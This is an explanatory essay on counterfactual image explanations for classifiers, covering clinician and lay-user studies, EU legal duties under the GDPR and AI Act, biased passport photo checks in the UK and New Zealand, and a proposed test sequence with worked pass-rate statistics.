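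In written feedback published with *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), which introduced the method, one of the radiologists called the counterfactuals more intuitive and said that, for most conditions, they increased confidence that the model was looking at the right feature. But the radiologist also noticed that the explanations missed some large masses that the model had correctly predicted. In many other cases, the changes appeared at the edge of an abnormality, or even in the opposite lung. The radiologist thought the model might have a different "interpretation" style. Another possibility is that the autoencoder used to make the videos could not redraw the abnormality itself. The study offered no way to distinguish between these possibilities.

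In *CheXplaining in Style*, Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) had radiologists help judge whether counterfactual X-rays were clinically relevant. This does not test faithfulness, because a change can be relevant to a disease even if the classifier does not use it. Kelly and colleagues generate counterfactuals of brain scans and skin lesions without a generative model, but leave the question of whether clinicians consider them useful for auditing to future work.

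### From understanding to better decisions

In pilot studies for the Two4Two experiment, participants called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Sixt and colleagues therefore dropped the question about fitness for use and asked only which attributes mattered. An organisation that shows people counterfactuals so that they can object to a faulty classifier would also have to explain why bias is a reason to object.

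Explanations can also make people more willing to accept bad advice. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which van der Waa and colleagues tested a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Counterfactual explanations did not help participants predict the right answer in new cases, and they followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. The radiologists' higher confidence would also be harmful if it extended to the classifier's mistakes.

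None of these studies tested people about whom a classifier had made a real decision. The lay participants judged invented animals, handwritten digits, street scenes, mushrooms and house prices. The clinicians judged images from existing collections, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The Two4Two participants had help that a patient or applicant would probably lack, including three training videos, a comprehension test and 50 images to compare. Even so, about one in five of those who saw counterfactuals wrongly concluded that the background mattered.

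## Legal duties and tests before release to affected people

A person whom a classifier has turned down may have a legal right to an explanation. In the European Union, that right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. Neither law sets a standard for altered images, so an organisation that wants to send them as explanations has to choose its own tests for them.

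### The GDPR and the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment

Two articles of the GDPR matter most, and the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted them together in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

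Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about the decision's significance and expected consequences. Neither article uses the word "explanation", which appears only in recital 71, part of the law's introductory text. Legal scholars have therefore disagreed about what the GDPR requires. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), some see only a very limited right to be informed, while others see a full right to explanation.

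The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, the company replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The actual assessment had rated her as not creditworthy, so the Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this account was false, which would make it an unfaithful explanation by the standard applied to image classifiers.

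The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The right's main purpose is to let them express their view and contest the decision. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data the process used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The organisation must give an explanation even if the system is complex.

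The judgment comes closest to endorsing counterfactuals in paragraph 62. There, the judges said that for profiling like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. They did not require such an explanation and left the national court to decide whether it would be enough.

The words "actually applied" may matter more for images than paragraph 62. An altered image can get a different result even if the method that made it never used the classifier, as He and Gori's brain scans did. Such an image would show a change that alters the result, but it would not describe what the classifier actually did. The case concerned a credit score, so a court would still have to extend this reasoning to images.

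The Vienna court had also asked whether the person must be able to check that the explanation is true. The Court required a true account but gave no method for checking it. If an organisation claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which then balances the interests in each case. A regulator could therefore test the explanation against information about an image classifier that the applicant never sees.

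### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the AI Act (current wording on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk) adds a second right, which applies even if the decision is not fully automated. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

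A decision by a caseworker who follows a classifier's output would therefore fall within Article 86, even though Article 22 of the GDPR might not apply. Annex III includes systems for employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. Article 86 excludes one Annex III category, critical infrastructure, and applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let consumers challenge decisions effectively.

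The date from which Article 86 applies is not entirely clear. According to the amended dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. However, the 2026 amendments postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the requirements for those systems, to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards.

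The amended text leaves unclear whether people can already use Article 86. They may be able to, because the article applies and the list in Annex III exists. But if no Annex III system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, the right has no practical effect before December 2027. An organisation that already makes such decisions would be safer assuming that people can use the right now.

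Many medical classifiers probably fall outside Article 86. It covers only Annex III, while the law firm Cobalt places medical devices under Annex I, whose rules apply from August 2028. The GDPR may not help a patient either if a doctor makes the diagnosis, because the decision is then not solely automated.

### What the law leaves open about images

None of these texts specifies what an image-based explanation should contain. Recital 58 of the GDPR allows "visualisation" where appropriate, so an organisation may use pictures. But no provision sets a minimum flip rate, limits how much a generative model may add, or settles whether one picture is enough.

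Paragraph 62 is also harder to satisfy with a picture than with a number such as an income, because the viewer has to work out what changed and by how much. The Two4Two participants who noticed a slight change in the background could not tell whether it mattered. A caption that names the change and states its effect on the score would come closer to what the Court described.

### Two passport photo checks that gave the wrong reason

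Elaine Owusu, a 22-year-old student from London, uploaded five different photographs to the British government's passport website. Each time, the automated check wrongly told her that her mouth looked open. She finally got a photograph approved by writing a note to say that it was closed. The BBC's *UK passport photo checker shows bias against dark-skinned women* (2020) reports her case together with a test of the check on 1,130 photographs of politicians, all of which met the official rules. The check rated these photographs as poor quality in the following shares:

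| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 22% | 15% |
| Lighter skin | 14% | 9% |

If the four groups were of similar size, the gap between 22% and 9% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The government said users could override the check, according to the BBC's *Passport facial recognition checks fail to work with dark skin*. But Biometric Update's *UK knowingly deploys biased facial recognition passport checking system* notes that the website then warned them of possible problems with their application, which may have discouraged some people from objecting.

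In New Zealand, an online check rejected a passport photograph of Richard Lee, an engineering student of Asian descent, on the grounds that his eyes were closed, although they were clearly open. The Irish Times' *Man of Asian descent has passport photo rejected for ‘closed eyes’* reported that a government spokesman called this a "generic error message" and said the lighting was uneven. Newshub's *Passport blunder sees photo rejected for 'closed eyes'* (2016) adds that Lee learned about a shadow and the uneven lighting only when he phoned. He then had new photographs taken, and the department accepted one.

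Neither service sent counterfactual images, but a poor one could have made the same mistake more convincing. If a method had altered Owusu's photograph until the check accepted it, a result showing her lips pressed together more tightly would have repeated the error message and led her to take a sixth photograph. If the check responded to how dark her skin looked, a faithful counterfactual would have changed the skin or the lighting and given her grounds to object. A generative model trained on accepted passport photographs could easily tighten the lips whether the check responded to her mouth or her skin, because accepted photographs normally show closed mouths.

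### Retaking, contesting and understanding

Lee could solve his problem with a new photograph, but Owusu had to contest the result. In other cases, such as a medical scan, the person affected may be able to do neither and only want to understand the decision. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may not serve another.

For a *retake*, the explanation must show something the person can change, such as the lighting, the background or the angle of the head. The suggested change must also work on the version of the classifier that will process the new photograph. The explanation does not have to mention every feature that affected the decision, as long as the suggested change is enough to reverse it.

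To *contest* a decision, a person needs to know about features they cannot change and features that should not have counted. The explanation must describe the version of the classifier that made the decision, even if the organisation has since replaced it. Because the objection concerns a past decision, the explanation can be useful even if it would fail after retraining. Since the Court treats contesting as the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h), an organisation that sends only retake advice may not meet its duty.

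Someone who can only *understand* the decision is most likely to read too much into the picture. A patient given an altered X-ray with a clear lung might take it for a forecast of recovery. The accompanying text should state that the picture shows what the classifier would have labelled healthy, not a prognosis or treatment goal.

### Why a retaken photograph needs a margin

A new photograph never exactly matches the counterfactual image, because the person's head position, the lighting and the camera noise all differ slightly. A counterfactual just past the decision boundary is therefore poor advice, since these differences can move the new photograph back across the boundary even when the person follows the advice carefully.

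Suppose the check accepts a photograph if its score is above zero. The counterfactual has the score m, and retakes that follow it also score m on average, with a normal spread of standard deviation σ. The probability that the check accepts a retake is then

P(accepted) = Φ(m / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m close to zero, about half of the retakes fail. With m = σ, 84% succeed, and a success rate of 95% requires m = 1.645σ.

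People may also make only part of the change. If the original photograph scored −2σ and the counterfactual scores σ, the full change raises the score by 3σ. Someone who makes 80% of the change gains 2.4σ and reaches an average score of 0.4σ, so their probability of acceptance is 66% instead of 84%. This assumes that the score rises evenly with the change, which may not be true of a real network.

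The actual spread can only be measured from real photographs, because a retake changes pose, shadows and focus together, which random pixel noise imitates poorly. The organisation should ask volunteers with rejected photographs to try again, and compare those who received the counterfactual with those who received only a standard message. This comparison group is essential because some retakes succeed without useful advice.

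For example, suppose the check accepts 80 of 100 retakes from people shown the counterfactual and 60 of 100 from people shown the standard message. The counterfactual then raises the acceptance rate by about 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 32. Without the second group, all 80 acceptances would appear to support the counterfactual. Lee's accepted photograph is weak evidence about the lighting for the same reason.

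Applicants could also upload the counterfactual itself, which the check would accept because the image was generated to pass it. They would then be submitting an altered passport photograph, possibly with a different facial shape. The service should mark counterfactuals clearly and refuse them as submissions.

### Objections to counterfactuals as advice

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that counterfactuals help people only under assumptions that often fail. The paper is mainly about loans, but most of its objections also apply to counterfactuals for photographs.

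First, people change a feature by taking an action, and that action may change other features too. An applicant who needs a higher income can look for a new job or wait for a raise. A new job resets the length of employment, so the lender may still refuse even if the income is high enough. Waiting increases both income and length of employment, so a smaller raise may be enough. Similarly, an applicant can remove glare from a photograph by taking off their glasses or moving a lamp, but moving the lamp may put half their face in shadow.

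An explanation may also leave out what must stay the same for the suggested change to work. An applicant told to earn more may change jobs without knowing that length of employment also counts. A counterfactual image shows everything that stays the same, but the viewer cannot tell which of those things the new classification depends on.

The distance measure is also a problem because it reflects the training data, not the effort a change requires. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income, and another's with $10,000. Pixel distance reflects effort even less. An applicant can change most of the pixels in a minute by standing in front of a different wall, but can't narrow their nose, which would change only a few.

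Advice can also conflict with a person's other goals. Barocas and colleagues mention someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance and would be worse off staying in their current job to satisfy a lender. A passport applicant who opens their eyes very wide might pass the automated check but break the rule that requires a neutral expression.

Even a change in the right direction can go too far. A lending model might favour people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more, and more light might improve a photograph until it washes out the face. There may also be more than two possible outcomes. A counterfactual that leads to a loan at a high interest rate does not show the applicant how to get a low one. Similarly, if a check grades photographs by quality, someone must choose which grade the counterfactual should aim for.

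The most serious objection to using counterfactuals to contest a decision is that the organisation chooses what to show. Barocas and colleagues warn that, because counterfactuals favour features that are easy to change, they can conceal that a decision depended largely on race or another fixed characteristic. In Owusu's case, a picture with a brighter lamp might have been valid, realistic and easy to follow, but it would have presented a fault in the check as a fault in her photograph.

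US credit law instead requires lenders to disclose the actual "principal reasons" for a refusal. The official guidance suggests finding them by comparing the applicant with average applicants rather than with the decision boundary. This can reveal what counted most against someone, even if they cannot change it. However, lenders can give a reason as vague as "length of employment" without saying whether it was too long or too short. An affected person may need both a principal reason to contest the decision and a counterfactual to obtain a different one.

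The remedies also have drawbacks. A lender would need to know about a person's health, family and plans to choose advice that suits their life, which invades their privacy. Offering many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, lets people choose for themselves but may reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the model. Barocas and colleagues recommend that organisations at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest a legal duty to act in the recipient's interest, and research on which changes have worked for earlier applicants. A photo service could do this research well because it already holds rejected and accepted photographs of the same people.

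These objections do not rule out counterfactual images, but they mean that even a technically perfect one can be bad advice. The tests therefore have to include people as well as classifiers.

### A test sequence

Researchers have mostly run the necessary tests separately. An organisation could combine them as follows, starting with the cheapest for each image and ending with those that require volunteers:

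| Test | Procedure | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Give the finished file to the deployed classifier | The image is not a counterfactual |
| Transfer | Give it to a distilled copy of the classifier | The change may exploit a quirk of one network |
| Planted shortcuts | Apply the method to classifiers with known biases | The method hides features that a classifier uses, or adds others |
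| Noise | Alter the image slightly, at random and deliberately | The result depends on details that nobody can reproduce |
| Retraining | Give the image to retrained versions | The advice may soon expire |
| Retake | Ask volunteers to follow the advice | The advice does not work in practice |
| Comprehension | Ask recipients what the decision depended on | The picture misleads people |

The validity test should use the exact file that the recipient will see, after any compression or resizing. It should also run the whole system, including the steps that find and crop the face, because a changed outline can shift the crop and alter the decision for an unrelated reason.

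Failing the transfer test should prompt an investigation rather than automatic rejection, because a faithful counterfactual image can fail if the copy of the classifier did not learn a pattern that the original uses. Someone may need such an image to contest a decision.

The planted-shortcut test evaluates the explanation method rather than any single picture it produces. For a passport check, developers could train one classifier to reject uneven lighting, a second to reject dark skin and a third to reject open mouths. They would then apply the method to the same photographs with each classifier. A suitable method should change the feature that each classifier uses. If it closes the mouth every time, it shows what accepted photographs look like rather than why each classifier rejected the original.

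The tests can use the measures for noise and retraining from the robustness studies described earlier. The changes tested should match those expected in use, such as camera noise from ordinary phones and retraining on the organisation's own schedule.

In the comprehension test, recipients should name the cause of the decision, predict which of several new photographs the classifier would accept, and choose between retaking the photograph and contesting the decision. Predicting the classifier's answers is harder than rating an explanation, and success at a related task is no substitute, as the house-price study by Röber and colleagues showed. The test also needs a comparison group that receives a plain written reason, because a picture adds risk without benefit if recipients do no better with it than with one sentence.

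### What the pass rates mean

Suppose 95% of the generated images are valid, 90% of the valid ones withstand noise, and 85% of those survive retraining. The share that passes all three tests is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.73

Out of 1,000 attempts, 950 images pass the first test, 855 also pass the second and about 727 pass all three. More than a quarter of the applicants would therefore receive no image, even though each test passes about 85% or more of the images that reach it.

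This multiplication works only because each rate refers to the images that passed the previous test. If the three rates had been measured separately on all 1,000 images, the combined share could be anywhere from 70% to 85%. It would be 70% if no image failed more than one test, and 85% if every image that failed either of the first two tests also failed the third. Published scores are usually measured separately, so multiplying them can give the wrong answer.

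Next, suppose the organisation checks 300 of the images that passed, using the retake test, and 12 fail. The estimated failure rate is p = 12/300 = 4%. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With n = 300 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%, so an organisation that had promised a failure rate below 5% could not yet claim to have achieved it.

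The failure rate can be above zero even if a test finds no failures. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. A service that passes such a test and sends 100,000 explanations a year could therefore still have 1,000 failures a year. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

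The calculation also assumes that the 300 cases resemble those of future recipients and are independent. Ten photographs of each of 30 volunteers would provide much less information than one photograph of each of 300 people.

An overall failure rate can hide failures concentrated in one group. Suppose 60 of the 300 participants are women with darker skin, and all 12 failures occur among them. The overall rate is 4%, but the rate in this group is 20%, with an interval of about 12% to 32%. The BBC's results give practical grounds for this concern. The organisation should therefore set a minimum sample size and a maximum failure rate for each group before testing.

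The laws described above set no pass marks, and no single figure would suit every use. A failed retake only delays a passport applicant, so a 4% failure rate may be tolerable if a person reviews the remaining cases. The same rate would be much harder to defend if a misleading picture could persuade a patient to delay treatment.

### When to withhold a picture or send several

Where Article 15(1)(h) applies, an organisation that withholds a counterfactual image must still explain to the person which data it used and how, even if a good counterfactual is difficult to make. A written reason and a review by a person would be the obvious replacement for the image.

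An organisation should never send an invalid image. It should stop using a method that hides planted shortcuts or misleads more people than a written reason does, since checking individual images cannot fix either problem. If tiny changes can alter the decision, the organisation should tell the person and offer a human review instead of choosing one image.

A counterfactual image that fails tests with noise, a retrained classifier or a retaken photo is unsuitable as advice, but it may still be an accurate account of the decision. If so, the organisation can provide it for contesting the decision, labelled with the classifier's version and a warning that following it may not help.

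Retraining a model can also invalidate advice that was sound when the organisation gave it. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. A photo service could similarly send a retake to a human examiner if the photo follows the service's advice but the new classifier rejects it. The examiner would still apply the official rules, so the service would be promising a fair review, not automatic approval.

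Several pictures are better than one when different changes are about equally small, as with the rejected profile photograph. Wachter and colleagues also considered a diverse set of counterfactuals more informative in many situations than the closest one alone. The caption must make clear whether each change is enough by itself or all of them are needed. People can learn much less about the model from two or three fixed pictures than from a tool that answers unlimited queries, so the risk of exposing the model is a weak reason to send only one.

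The hardest case is a counterfactual that changes a protected characteristic. If a passport check accepts a woman's photograph only after a method lightens her skin, sending her the altered image as advice would be insulting and useless. But replacing it with one that has brighter lighting would hide the evidence she needs most. The service should tell her in words that the result changed with skin tone, have a person decide whether to accept her photograph, and give the altered image to whoever investigates the check, and to her if she asks.
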